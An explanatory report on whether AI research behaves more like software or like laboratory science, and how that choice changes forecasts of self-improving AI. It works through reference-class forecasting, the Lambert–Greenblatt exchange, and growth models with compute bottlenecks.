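# Is AI research like software or like laboratory science? How the comparison changes forecasts of self-improving AI

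## What is being forecast, and what a reference class is

In software-driven recursive self-improvement, AI systems improve the algorithms and training methods of their successors while the stock of computing hardware stays fixed. People have done most of this work so far, with growing help from AI systems. The forecast begins when AI systems take over the research at a company. The company has the same chips as before and no extra staff. Progress could then speed up, continue at roughly its old pace, or fade.

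A forecast can reasonably leave out better hardware at first. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that a company can put an improved AI system to work on research almost as soon as it exists, whereas improved chips require factories and data centres that take years to build. AI systems that get better and faster at research act as a larger research workforce, which then produces still better AI systems. They estimate that once AI systems do research at expert level, at running costs like today's, the computing power of a single leading company could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies now employ. They also identify four frictions that could slow this growth: improvements get harder to find, experiments use up computing power, some tasks may resist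 automation, and some steps take a long time however many researchers there are.

### One cycle of AI research

Suppose a researcher suspects that a change to the rule for adjusting a model's internal numbers during training would let the model learn the same things with less computation. Having the idea takes thought and some taste. Coding it takes a few hours or days, and AI systems now do much of that work. The team then trains small models with and without the change, several times and at a few sizes, because a gain in one small model may be luck and may vanish in a larger one. Then somebody has to read the results and decide whether to drop the idea, alter it, or run a bigger trial.

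Researchers combine the ideas that survive in a large training run, called pretraining, in which the new model learns to predict text by training on an enormous collection of it. Chan and colleagues say such runs can last three months or more. Developers then train the model on examples of good answers and on tasks where a computer can check the result, so that it can write programs or carry out instructions. One use of the finished model is in the next cycle. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* uses the term ASARA ("AI Systems for AI R&D Automation") for a system that could handle the entire cycle alone, from choosing the research question to refining the new model.

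Research labour (L) is the work of coming up with ideas, writing code and interpreting results. Computing power has three uses. Experiment compute (E) is used for trial runs, training compute for the large run, and inference compute for running existing models, including any that act as researchers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only about 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on final training runs and about 90% on experiments, a category that includes all training that did not directly shape a released model. On fixed hardware the three uses compete, since a chip running an automated researcher cannot run that researcher's experiment at the same time.

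Researchers also have to wait, mostly during training runs. Some of this is serial time, which more researchers or machines cannot shorten. If the next trial depends on the result of the last one, it cannot start until the last one finishes.

### Algorithmic efficiency

With the hardware fixed, progress has to come from using it better. Algorithmic efficiency (A) is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given capability level, so a method that halves this compute doubles A.

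Cunningham and colleagues illustrate it with GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, and its pretraining loss, a score for how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. Between 2019 and 2026, the training time needed to match GPT-2's loss fell by a factor of 700, which they translate into a 700-fold increase in A. (Time stands in for compute here, which is exact only if the hardware is unchanged.) On average, A grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year. GPT-2's loss is now a modest target, though, and they note that a fuller account would cover what models can do after further training and allow for gains that differ between small and large runs.

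Raising A feeds back into research because the same chips can then train a more capable model. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes two channels, capability and efficiency. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can perform. Efficiency is the research output that AI gets from a unit of compute on the tasks it already performs. It concerns running models, so it is not the same quantity as A. Efficiency gains act like adding more automated researchers. On their own, they eventually stall because the tasks that AI cannot do become the bottleneck.

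### Feedback, automation, acceleration, explosion

People arguing about self-improving AI often misunderstand each other because they use "recursive self-improvement" to mean different things. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found the phrase used for any feedback from AI to AI research, for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, and for fully autonomous improvement. Cunningham and colleagues drop it as a technical term and define four others.

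A feedback loop exists when a system's outputs later become its inputs. Most technologies have something like this. For example, better chips run the software that engineers use to design the next generation of chips. AI has had such loops for a long time.

Research is automatable when AI can, without help, make improvements at least as good as those of human researchers at equal cost. Automatable research may still not be automated, because a company may be slow to change its habits or a regulator may require people to do the work.

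Self-sustaining acceleration is growth in AI capability that keeps speeding up with no growth in people, hardware or other outside inputs. Whether it happens depends on how the pace of improvement responds to the level already reached. Suppose A has doubled. If the amount researchers add to A each month has also doubled, A is still growing by the same percentage a month, and progress is steady. If the monthly addition has tripled, the percentage is rising, and progress is accelerating. If the addition has grown by only half, the percentage is falling, and progress fizzles out even though every month still brings an improvement. People may still do part of the work during acceleration, because the definition only requires that their number stay constant. So acceleration could in principle begin before research is fully automatable.

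Cunningham and colleagues use a strict definition of an intelligence explosion, in which AI capabilities become infinite in finite time. If the first doubling takes twelve months, the next six, the next three and so on, infinitely many doublings fit within two years. Acceleration alone isn't enough. If the doublings take twelve months, then six, four, three and so on, with the nth taking 12/n months, each is faster than the last, but their total length grows without limit, so capabilities never become infinite. No physical process reaches infinity, and Chan and colleagues use the term more loosely, for AI-driven progress that compresses years of advances into months or less. A burst that lasts a year and then fades could meet their definition but not the strict one, so two forecasters can predict the same progress and disagree about whether to call it an intelligence explosion.

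Bursts of that kind are quite possible. Suppose a training method has two necessary steps that each use half the compute, and AI is very good at improving one of them. Even if that step ends up needing no compute, the method becomes only twice as efficient, and then the gains stop until somebody improves the other step. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt.

Forecasters also have to specify what is accelerating. AI systems could become extremely good at narrow tasks that make training cheaper, where a computer can check each result, without improving nearly as fast at tasks in the wider economy. Cunningham and colleagues think that near-term acceleration is more likely to be confined to such narrow abilities, although they allow that this progress may spill over to other tasks.

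### Good's inference

The best-known argument goes straight from the second of these definitions to the fourth. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human being. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

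The steps before the last one are hard to fault. The last one does not follow, because the next design could be better by any amount and take any length of time. If a machine designs a successor 10% more capable than itself, that successor designs one 5% more capable, and the gain keeps halving, then every machine designs a better one, but the total gain never gets much above 21%.

Cunningham and colleagues give two reasons why real research might behave like this: ideas may get harder to find once the easy ones run out, and the loop may be limited by some input that AI cannot supply. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) adds that methods of judging results may not scale up fast enough to keep the loop going. None of these reasons shows that the explosion will not happen. A machine as far beyond us as Good's might find ideas easily enough to make up for their growing difficulty. That depends on magnitudes,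 and Eliezer Yudkowsky recast the question in those terms in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, which is about the rate of growth that comes from reinvesting thought in better thinking.

### Predicting a case from its class

Nobody has seen AI take over AI research, so there is no record of it from which to estimate those magnitudes. One response is to use the record of something similar. *Intuitive Prediction*, by the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky (1977), contrasts two ways of forecasting. In the "internal approach", the forecaster studies the details of the case, such as the plan, the people and the likely obstacles. In the "external approach", the forecaster treats the case as one of many and looks up how the others turned out. Those other cases are the reference class. Kahneman and Tversky argued that plans regularly overrun because people rely heavily on the internal approach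 even when good records exist. Each possible delay is unlikely, but there are so many that some delay is likely. Later writers, including Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) in *Timid choices and bold forecasts*, call the two approaches the inside view and the outside view.

Kahneman's favourite illustration, which he recounted in McKinsey Quarterly, was a writing project of his own. He asked a colleague, Seymour, how similar teams had fared. Seymour estimated that 40% had failed and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. Planners have since turned this kind of comparison into a formal method. *From Nobel Prize to project management* describes the method's first use in planning, on a tram line in Edinburgh, and reports that the American Planning Association endorsed it in 2005.

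The procedure in *Intuitive Prediction* has five steps, and its example is a publisher guessing the sales of a new book. The publisher picks a class of comparable books and finds that they sell 4,000 copies on average. Going by the manuscript alone, the publisher would guess 12,000. Next comes an estimate of how good such guesses are. If the publisher can tell which of two manuscripts will sell better 80% of the time, where coin-tossing would give 50%, the measure of predictability is 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. The last step moves the guess towards the class average in proportion:

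4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800 copies.

However, a book belongs to many classes, such as books by the same author, books on the same topic, and hardcover novels in general. Each class has its own average, and nothing marks one class as the right one to use. This is called the reference class problem. Kahneman and Tversky described a trade-off between broad and narrow classes. A broad class has many members, so its distribution is well known, but those members may have little in common with the case being forecast. The members of a narrow class are more similar to the case, but there are so few of them that the case may fall outside the range of their outcomes.

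The choice of reference class matters more when the direct guess is less reliable. Suppose the author's earlier books sold 2,000 copies on average and books on the topic sold 6,000. With a guess of 12,000 and a predictability of 0.6, the two classes give forecasts of 8,000 and 9,600. With a predictability of 0.2, they give 4,000 and 7,200. When the forecaster knows little about the case itself, the forecast depends mostly on the class, and for AI systems that do their own research there is no record of past predictions to learn from.

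Kahneman and Tversky accepted that some problems, such as predicting the date of an effective cure for leukaemia, are nearly unique. They thought that a forecaster can sometimes still find a reference class by changing the quantity being forecast. For example, nobody can sensibly compare the costs of development projects in different technologies, but their percentage overruns are comparable. Similarly, there is no reference class for when AI will improve itself rapidly, but there is one for how much more research effort a field needed to keep its progress steady, which includes agriculture, computer chips and software.

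Kahneman and Tversky conceded that a forecast pulled towards the class average will very rarely predict an outcome beyond everything observed before, as an intelligence explosion would be. They defended the method on the grounds that a fallible forecaster who tries to predict rare exceptions will also predict many that never happen. That is a good defence for a publisher with hundreds of titles, but a weaker one for a single event with very high stakes, where the range of outcomes may matter more than the best guess. Kahneman and Tversky also warned that nobody had yet evaluated their procedure systematically.

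### The two comparisons

The software-like comparison treats AI research as software or mathematics, where the pace of progress depends on good ideas and the labour to carry them out. A programmer who thinks of a faster way to sort a list can write and test it the same afternoon, and a mathematician needs even less equipment. AI research looks similar in that its product is code, the work is almost entirely digital, many results come with a clear score, and AI agents can make a change and quickly observe the effect. On this view AI research is idea-bound, meaning that an extra unit of research labour would speed progress more than an extra unit of experiment compute. Millions of automated researchers would then speed progress enormously, limited mainly by the growing difficulty of finding the next improvement. Most forecasts of a rapid intelligence explosion on fixed hardware rely on this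 view.

The experimental-science comparison treats AI research as a natural science, where the number, cost and duration of experiments limit progress. If a biology laboratory hired ten times as many brilliant people but kept the same benches and incubators, it would have more hypotheses than it could test, and its cultures would grow no faster. AI research looks similar, because theory seldom predicts whether a new training method will work. Researchers have to train a model to find out, and trials on small models may reveal little about large ones. On this view AI research is compute-bound, and an extra unit of experiment compute would speed progress more than an extra unit of research labour. Automated researchers on fixed hardware would spend much of their time waiting for chips. They could choose better experiments and waste fewer, but beyond that the pace would depend on how many trials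 the chips can run and how long each one takes.

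## Choosing what AI research is compared with

"Software" and "natural science" each cover very different kinds of work, so a forecaster who chooses a comparison by its label can choose the wrong one. Stockfish, a free chess program, is software, but its developers try out changes by running large numbers of tests on a shared network of computers. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) measures the research effort behind Stockfish by the number of tests completed each day, in effect treating it as an experimental field. Some biology is more like software, since a researcher who compares gene sequences on a laptop doesn't have to wait for anything to grow.

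It is safer to compare AI research with fields that have the same limits on progress. Five features of a field matter most in this comparison.

### Five features

The first is how easy it is to check a result. When checking is easy, researchers can try many ideas and drop the bad ones, and AI systems can train on the ones that pass. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* gives the example of mathematics, where a system can write a huge number of problems, keep those whose answers are correct, and learn from them.

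The resources one experiment needs determine how many ideas a fixed stock of equipment can try, and the waiting time determines how soon one idea can build on the last. The number of experiments that can run at once matters because there would be very many automated researchers. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* treats this as a separate limit and says that whether progress explodes depends partly on how quickly better technology raises the ceiling on useful parallel work. The futurist Ramez Naam is pessimistic about that ceiling. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, he argues that more agents get through many problems faster, but that their gains on harder problems shrink very quickly. He adds that he has less experimental data than he would like.

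The last feature is whether small trials predict the results of large ones. If they do, researchers can settle most questions with small ones, and the resources needed for a full-size experiment matter much less.

The table scores four fields on these features. The entries are rough judgements about typical work, not measurements.

| Feature | Software | Mathematics | Wet-lab biology | AI research |
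|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of checking a result | Low: automatic tests catch many errors | Low if a computer can check the proof, higher if experts must read it | High: measurements are noisy and need repeating | Low for a single score, high for whether a model is more useful |
| Cost of one experiment | Very low | Very low | High: materials, equipment, skilled staff | Low for a small trial, enormous for a full-size run |
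| Waiting time per experiment | Seconds to hours | Little beyond thinking time | Days to months | Minutes to days for a small trial, months for a full-size run |
| Experiments at once | Very many | Very many | As many as the benches and staff allow | Many small trials or very few large runs |
| Do small trials predict large ones? | Usually, though heavy use exposes new faults | A proof covers every case, but a pattern in small cases may break | Often poorly: many results in cells fail in people | Partly, and researchers disagree about how far |

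AI research lies between software and biology, and where it falls depends on the size of the trial. A small trial is much like a software test. A full-size run constrains researchers more than most biology experiments do, because it takes up most of a lab's equipment for three months, and few biology labs commit that much to one experiment. Mathematics is the least useful comparison, since a proof settles a question for every case and nothing in AI research does that.

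A lot depends on the last row. Chan and colleagues say the evidence on it is mixed, though researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models. Forethought cites OpenAI's finding that it could predict certain properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute.

### The parts of AI research

The features also vary within AI research. A kernel is a short program that carries out one basic operation, such as multiplying two tables of numbers, on a chip. A better kernel gives the same answer in less time, and anyone can confirm that in seconds, so kernel writing is like software on every row. Inference tuning, which makes a finished model run faster or on fewer chips, is nearly as convenient. Some methods, such as storing the model's numbers with fewer digits, change its answers slightly. Somebody then has to measure the loss of quality, but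 this doesn't take a new training run.

Architecture, the design of the network itself, is somewhere in the middle. Coding a new design is quick, but finding out whether it is better takes training runs at more than one size.

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for success at a task. If a computer can score the task, this part of AI research is close to software. According to Transformer, the game-playing system AlphaZero mastered chess in four hours of such training. Reinforcement learning research is much less like software when success is hard to score, or when researchers want to know whether a skill learned on one task carries over to others.

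Data work, which means finding, writing and selecting the material that models learn from, is the kind of AI research least like software. Dwarkesh's *The sample efficiency black hole* says that teaching models each skill takes at least hundreds of human experts, who write example answers and marking schemes. The essay argues that data is the main driver of progress, because companies that are behind catch up within months. They can copy a rival's data by collecting the answers of its public model, but they can't copy its training tricks that way. This argument is suggestive but not conclusive, because companies also learn tricks from published papers and from staff who change jobs. If the essay is right, much of recent progress came from the part of AI research that automated programmers would speed up least.

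### Which comparisons forecasters have used

Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* compares AI research to software, on the assumption that a great deal of it is "essentially reducible to the engineering of software". Forecasters who want numbers need records to base them on, and they have taken those records from quite different sources.

In the Forethought report, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson compare past gains in algorithmic efficiency with growth in the number of human researchers to estimate the strength of the feedback loop before it exists. Their records cover image recognition, translation, game playing and language models. They put the most weight on language models, because the first automated researchers will probably be language models and because that analysis used far more data than the others. As an outside check, they look at algorithms in general, where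 progress varied widely. On large problems, close to half of the families of algorithms hardly improved over several decades, while around a quarter doubled their efficiency in under a year on average.

Erdil and colleagues also wanted estimates for software, so they used data on chess, computer vision, reinforcement learning, linear programming (finding the best plan within fixed limits) and SAT solvers (programs that look for a way to make a long logical formula true). They had 255 measurements of progress for chess, but only a single average rate of improvement for each of the other four. For those four, they measured research effort by the number of people who had published papers on the subject.

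Economists have tended to start with fields less similar to AI research. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb studied fields including farming, computer chips and drugs, and found that steady progress took more and more research labour. These fields have long records that cover the whole path from easy early discoveries to hard later ones. Farming and drug research also depend on slow physical trials, so a forecaster who uses them treats AI research more like laboratory science.

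Others use Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval's estimate of how easily American factories replace workers with machines. They do so because nobody has a good direct measurement of how easily research labour replaces experiment compute, and economic models of AI research often put compute in the place of capital, meaning machines and buildings. But a factory machine can take over a worker's task, whereas an experiment gives a researcher information and an idea gives the experimenter something to test, so neither obviously does the other's job. It is hard to say which row of the table would make a factory a good guide to how easily research labour replaces compute.

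### Lambert's case against a fast takeoff, and Greenblatt's reply

The best-known exchange about these comparisons is about *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in which AI systems speed up AI research by a factor of two and eventually by a hundred or more. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the Tülu 3 language models, replied in April 2025 with *State of play of AI progress*, published on Interconnects.

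Lambert argues that speed-ups of that size would be possible only if inefficient computing and the difficulty of carrying out ideas were all that held AI research back. Those problems are real, and AI will get very good at them because they have simple measures, such as how much training text the chips process or how low the loss goes. But he doesn't think they are what limits progress. Researchers spend their time looking through data, building intuitions and gambling on large runs. While working on Tülu 3, his team found that a small set of artificial examples about following instructions also improved the model's mathematics and reasoning. He calls this a lucky find that no one could have made by optimizing a single score.

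He contrasts this with AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which far surpassed human players in a domain that, unlike AI research, was self-contained. He also thinks recent progress has tracked growth in compute too closely to be self-sustaining, and that companies short of chips will not give automated researchers billions of dollars' worth of them.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who thinks a rapid explosion is likely, replied that much of this is compatible with the scenario. *AI 2027* forecasts only a fivefold speed-up from AI that does all the coding, and Greenblatt expects about threefold. The larger speed-ups come later, from AI that outperforms the best people at all of AI research, including the messy data work and the search for new approaches. Such systems would also be fast and cheap. In the scenario, a fifth of a company's compute runs 200,000 copies at 40 times human speed,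 equivalent to about 8 million workers, and research goes about 25 times faster.

Greenblatt thinks the disagreement is about how hard it is to get from an excellent programmer to an excellent researcher. The scenario allows about five years of human work at today's pace for this step, and he thinks three to ten years is more plausible than thirty. The field went from AlexNet, the image-recognition network that began the deep-learning boom, to GPT-4 in about ten years, although he accepts that growing compute accounted for much of that progress. He also thinks companies can train AI on research judgement directly, by rewarding ideas that improve small models or by having it forecast the results of training runs.

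He thinks the argument about scarce chips is weak because the cost of running a model at a given level of performance has been falling by a factor of 9 to 40 a year. Faster progress would therefore soon save more compute than the automated researchers use. He accepts, however, that companies' present reluctance to put all their compute into research is some evidence of lower returns.

"Messy" can mean two things here. Data work may be messy because it takes judgement that current systems lack, in which case Greenblatt's reply succeeds, since the later systems are assumed to have that judgement. Or it may be messy because nobody can tell what a dataset will do without training a model on it. Then even a brilliant researcher has to run the experiment, and a million of them have to share the chips. The Tülu 3 example fits both readings, because a better researcher might have predicted the effect,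 or it might have been unpredictable. Greenblatt says the size of the speed-up from better labour is an open question, and the exchange doesn't settle it.

In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (2026) concedes more about what AI can do than he did a year earlier. He says superhuman coding assistants are overturning many earlier claims about how hard AI models are to build, and he expects a year or more of rapid progress. But he thinks a self-improvement loop must be closed, bring a bigger gain with each round, and keep running without losing efficiency. He expects friction to break all three conditions, so that progress will look closer to linear than exponential.

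One friction is that the research AI can automate is too narrow. Agents can already run trials by themselves to lower a model's loss, as in Andrej Karpathy's *autoresearch* project, but people don't always find a model with a lower loss more useful. In post-training, the stage after pretraining, Lambert estimates that over 90% of the difficulty is in the last 1–3% of performance. The best researchers make many separate ideas work together, and he considers this a very different skill from improving one score.

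Most of the later evidence concerns narrow, well-specified tasks. According to Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, METR estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on such tasks at about twice its rate between March 2024 and October 2025. Both men could accept that estimate, since Lambert expected AI to do well on well-specified tasks. Some critics of the study attribute the faster improvement to Anthropic's fast-growing spending on compute.

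### How the choice goes wrong

The easiest mistake is to pick the comparison that gives the answer one wanted, which is possible even when comparing AI research only with other software. On the central estimates of Erdil and colleagues, one percent more total research effort eventually brought about 0.8 percent more efficiency in chess and about 3.5 percent more in SAT solvers. In the usual model, progress fades if that gain is below 1 percent and speeds up if it is above, so a forecaster who chooses chess will predict fading progress and one who chooses SAT solvers will predict accelerating progress.

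Even an honest choice of comparisons can be biased, because some fields lack usable data. Bloom and colleagues say they chose their cases mainly by whether they could measure both the ideas and the research behind them. They wanted to include the falling price of light, but too many kinds of research had contributed to it, from electric generators to LEDs. This way of choosing favors fields with one clear output and one traceable research effort. AI research looks more like lighting, since cheaper training comes from code, data and training methods together. A forecaster can guard against both problems by scoring the features and fixing the weights before looking up any rate of progress, and by reporting the classes that dropped out.

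A field's record of progress can also mislead when its inputs grew together. Suppose a field doubled its researchers, computers and efficiency every year. We couldn't tell from that record whether the progress came from the researchers, the computers or some mixture of the two. These explanations lead to very different forecasts of progress on fixed hardware.

The same problem arises when effort and results rise in step. In Bloom and colleagues' data for the whole American economy, the correlation between research effort and productivity is 0.974. Erdil and colleagues use a rule of thumb for what this costs when one tries to separate the effect of adding researchers from the effect of ideas getting harder to find:

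useful observations ≈ 67 × (1 − 0.974²) ≈ 3

The 67 years of data provide about as much information as three would. The ratio of the two effects is easier to estimate, but only if we assume that the measured research effort drove productivity.

Forethought's language-model records come from years when compute was growing fast. Eth and Davidson raise this objection and cut their estimate of the loop's strength by about half to allow for it. They add that researchers may have been making easy discoveries at each new scale of hardware, and that these would stop if the hardware stopped growing.

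The remaining error is to treat AI research as one activity. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* points out that the standard model, taken literally, implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Few people believe this. Some research tasks need an ability that no amount of weaker labour can replace, and a single average for all research hides them.

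### Mixing classes by weight

Since no single class fits, a forecaster can use several and weight each one. Eth and Davidson do this on a small scale. Their sources suggested that the efficiency of training language models doubled about every eight months and the efficiency of running them about every four. They thought the slower figure left out some improvements and the faster one included some unrelated to software, so they used six months, the midpoint.

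The average speed of progress across two fields depends on whether one averages their doubling times or their rates. Efficiency doubled about every nine months in computer vision and about every 6.3 years in linear programming, so the average doubling time is about 42 months. Averaging the number of doublings per year, 1.33 for vision and 0.16 for linear programming, gives one doubling every 16 months. Averaging rates is right for a field that spends half its time at each speed, while averaging doubling times is right for a field that makes half its doublings at each speed.

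The meaning of the weights matters even more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that automation would make research 10 times faster if AI research is like software and 1.5 times faster if it is like biology, and that the weights are 60% and 40%. If the weights express doubt about which comparison is true, the average speed-up is

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 1.5 = 6.6

but nobody should expect 6.6. The honest forecast is a 60% chance of something near 10 and a 40% chance of something near 1.5.

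If the weights describe the work itself, so that 60% of the time needed for an advance goes on software-like tasks and 40% on laboratory-like ones, and every advance needs both, then the time left is

0.6 ÷ 10 + 0.4 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 0.33

of what it was, and research goes only about 3 times faster. Making the software-like part infinitely fast would raise that to just 3.75. The same two weights therefore support a likely tenfold speed-up or a fairly confident threefold one, and forecasts that mention a "mixture" often don't say which kind they mean.

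Weights of the second kind will also change as automation proceeds. Forethought expects researchers who are short of chips to move towards work that needs few large experiments, such as improving prompts and the tools around a finished model, which would make the mixture more software-like. In *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, by contrast, each new generation of agents quickly collects the gains within its reach and then hits diminishing returns, and companies go back to spending on human researchers. If that is right, the work left after each round is the part that was least like software to begin with, and the mixture becomes less software-like.

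## Writing both comparisons as one equation

Forecasters usually represent both comparisons with one equation from growth economics, which the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how research raises productivity. The equation's numbers differ between the software and experimental-science comparisons, and a little algebra shows which of those numbers change the forecast.

### Research effort and harder ideas

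The Jones equation gives the speed at which algorithmic efficiency rises:

rate of improvement in A = δ × R^λ × A^(1−β)

R is total research effort and δ is a constant that sets the units. Researchers who work at the same time sometimes try the same idea, so λ is at most 1. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make improvements only twice as fast. β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find, which is easier to see after dividing both sides by A:

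growth rate of A = δ × R^λ ÷ A^β

Suppose β is 0.5 and the research team stays the same size. By the time A has quadrupled, its percentage growth rate has halved. The growth rate falls as A rises for any β above zero, so a fixed team of people cannot produce self-sustaining acceleration.

Growth stays steady when research effort grows just fast enough to offset the rising difficulty. This happens when λ times the growth rate of R equals β times the growth rate of A, so A grows λ/β times as fast as R. This ratio is r, the returns to research. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, r is 1.2, and a field that increases its research effort by 10% a year can sustain 12% annual growth in efficiency.

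The definition of r includes the word "eventually" because extra effort takes time to have its full effect. If a company doubled its research effort once and kept it there, growth in A would jump and then fall back as the easier improvements ran out. In the long run, A would be 2^r times as high as it would otherwise have been, or about 2.3 times as high if r is 1.2.

### When AI supplies the labour

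Now suppose AI systems can do all of the research as well as people can. The Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets research labour equal to the computing power used to run AI researchers multiplied by their efficiency. With the hardware fixed, a doubling of A then doubles the research workforce. If labour is the only input to research, R can be replaced by a constant times A:

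rate of improvement in A = constant × A^(1−β+λ)

growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ−β)

The growth rate rises with A if λ is greater than β, that is, if r is greater than 1. If r equals 1, growth is exponential. If r is below 1, the growth rate falls even though AI does all the work. Eth and Davidson think the feedback could overcome diminishing returns, which in this model means r could be above 1.

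This step also assumes that the compute needed to run an AI researcher falls as fast as the compute needed to train one, which is what A measures.

Ord uses r differently from this report, for the whole exponent 1 + λ − β. The threshold is still 1, but when λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, r is 1.1 in his paper and 1.2 here.

The value of r determines whether progress speeds up, but not how quickly. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, each doubling of A takes about 7% less time than the one before. If the first takes six months, A becomes infinite in the model after about seven and a half years. With λ at 0.3 and β at 0.25, r is still 1.2, but each doubling is only about 3% shorter, and A takes nearly fifteen years to become infinite. In the faster case, a thousandfold gain takes 45 months, compared with 60 months at a steady growth rate. A forecaster who believes r is slightly above 1 should expect several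 years that look a lot like ordinary progress.

People also do some of the research at the start. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, define research labour as the number of human researchers plus AI copies. If a company has 1,000 human researchers and AI labour equivalent to another 1,000, a 1% rise in A adds only 0.5% to total labour, so progress accelerates at that moment only if r is above 2. This threshold falls towards 1 as AI labour outgrows human labour.

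Ord adds two cautions about the mathematics. The first is that, because the equation uses a power of A, any faster-than-exponential growth it describes reaches infinity in finite time. Some other plausible formulas avoid this. If the rate of improvement is A × log(A), for example, the growth rate keeps rising but A stays finite at every date. The doublings in the earlier discussion of definitions, which took twelve months, then six, four and three, follow this pattern.

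The model also assumes that each improvement feeds back into research at once, whereas a real company has to train and deploy a new AI system first. Ord shows that growth cannot reach infinity in finite time unless the length of each improvement cycle shrinks rapidly towards zero.

Because the model adds AI labour without making the AI smarter, Ord calls the result a labour explosion. He treats it as something of a lower bound, since a company could also use its researchers to make the AI more intelligent.

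### Adding experiments

So far the model is the software-like comparison in its purest form, since research needs only thinking. The experimental-science comparison adds experiment compute, E. Whitfill and Wu combine the two inputs with a constant-elasticity function, a standard tool in economics for inputs that can partly replace each other:

R = [(1−s) × E^ρ + s × L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1) ÷ σ

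The weight s sets how much labour counts. The elasticity of substitution, σ, is the percentage by which a cost-minimising company would raise its compute per researcher if researchers became 1% more expensive relative to compute. When σ is 1, the formula simplifies to R = E^(1−s) × L^s, and s is labour's share, the percentage by which effort rises when labour rises by 1%.

An example with invented numbers shows how much σ matters. Labour and experiment compute start at one unit each, with equal weights, and labour then rises 100-fold while compute stays the same. Research effort rises about 30-fold if σ is 2, 10-fold if σ is 1, and not quite 2-fold if σ is 0.5. If labour rises a millionfold instead, the increases are about 250,000-fold, 1,000-fold and 2-fold, in the same order.

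To find the condition for an explosion, assume for now that better algorithms make thinking cheaper and leave the cost of an experiment unchanged.

If σ is above 1, labour can largely substitute for experiments. Once AI researchers are numerous, the labour term is much larger than the compute term, and effort grows in proportion to A, as it did when labour was the only input. Progress then accelerates if r is above 1.

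If σ equals 1, a 1% rise in A raises effort by only s percent. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λs−β), which rises if λ × s is greater than β. Dividing by β and s gives the condition:

r > 1 ÷ s

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, consider a case in which compute's share is about two thirds. Labour's share is then one third, so r has to exceed 3 for an explosion. They conclude that the effective returns in this case are too low.

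If σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling. As labour grows without limit, the labour term shrinks to zero (because ρ is negative), leaving (1−s)^(1/ρ) × E. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* works through a case with ρ at −0.2, or σ at about 0.83, in which an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would speed up software progress by a factor of about 30. Equal weights on labour and compute give roughly that number, since 2^5 is 32. With σ at 0.5, the same weights limit the speed-up to a factor of 2.

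Once effort is near its ceiling, R is effectively constant and the growth rate of A falls as A rises, just as it does for a fixed team of people. Whitfill and Wu conclude that an explosion with σ below 1 is possible only if ideas get easier to find as efficiency rises (a negative β). They think this is fairly implausible, because human researchers alone could then have set off an explosion.

A company could postpone the ceiling by moving chips from thinking to experiments as thinking requires less compute. But if half of its research chips already run experiments, this can at most double E.

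A ceiling still allows a few years of dramatic growth. The growth rate of A stays above its starting level only until A has risen by a factor of the ceiling raised to the power r. With a ceiling of 32 and an r of 1, that is at most a 32-fold gain, which would take almost four years at the recent pace of about 2.5-fold a year. With an r of 2, the limit is about 1,000-fold, or seven and a half years at the same pace. Either gain could happen fast enough to meet Chan and colleagues' looser definition of an intelligence explosion, though in the model the explosion would then fade.

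### Do better algorithms make experiments cheaper?

All of this assumed that the compute needed for an experiment stays the same. Tom Davidson objected to that assumption in reply to Whitfill and Wu. He argued that if better software halves the compute needed for a given piece of work, a company can run twice as many AI researchers and also twice as many experiments on the same chips.

A then multiplies both E and L in the equation. The constant-elasticity function has constant returns to scale, so multiplying both inputs by A multiplies the result by A, whatever σ is. Research effort again grows in proportion to A, and the condition goes back to r > 1. A low σ makes the scarcer input limit research effort, but here neither input becomes scarcer relative to the other. Whitfill and Wu accepted this argument, provided that the same algorithmic progress makes both activities more efficient.

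To cover intermediate cases, let θ be the percentage by which the cost of an experiment falls when A rises by 1%. When σ is below 1, research effort eventually grows only as fast as the number of experiments, so the condition is r > 1/θ. The table gives the condition for different values of σ and θ, assuming labour's share is one third.

| | Experiments get no cheaper (θ = 0) | Experiments get cheaper half as fast as thinking (θ = 0.5) | Experiments get cheaper as fast as thinking (θ = 1) |
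|---|---|---|---|
| σ above 1 | r > 1 | r > 1 | r > 1 |
| σ equal to 1 | r > 3 | r > 1.5 | r > 1 |
| σ below 1 | Impossible while β is positive | r > 2 | r > 1 |

The right-hand column shows why a forecaster can believe in a compute bottleneck and still expect an explosion. The debate about σ matters only if θ is below 1.

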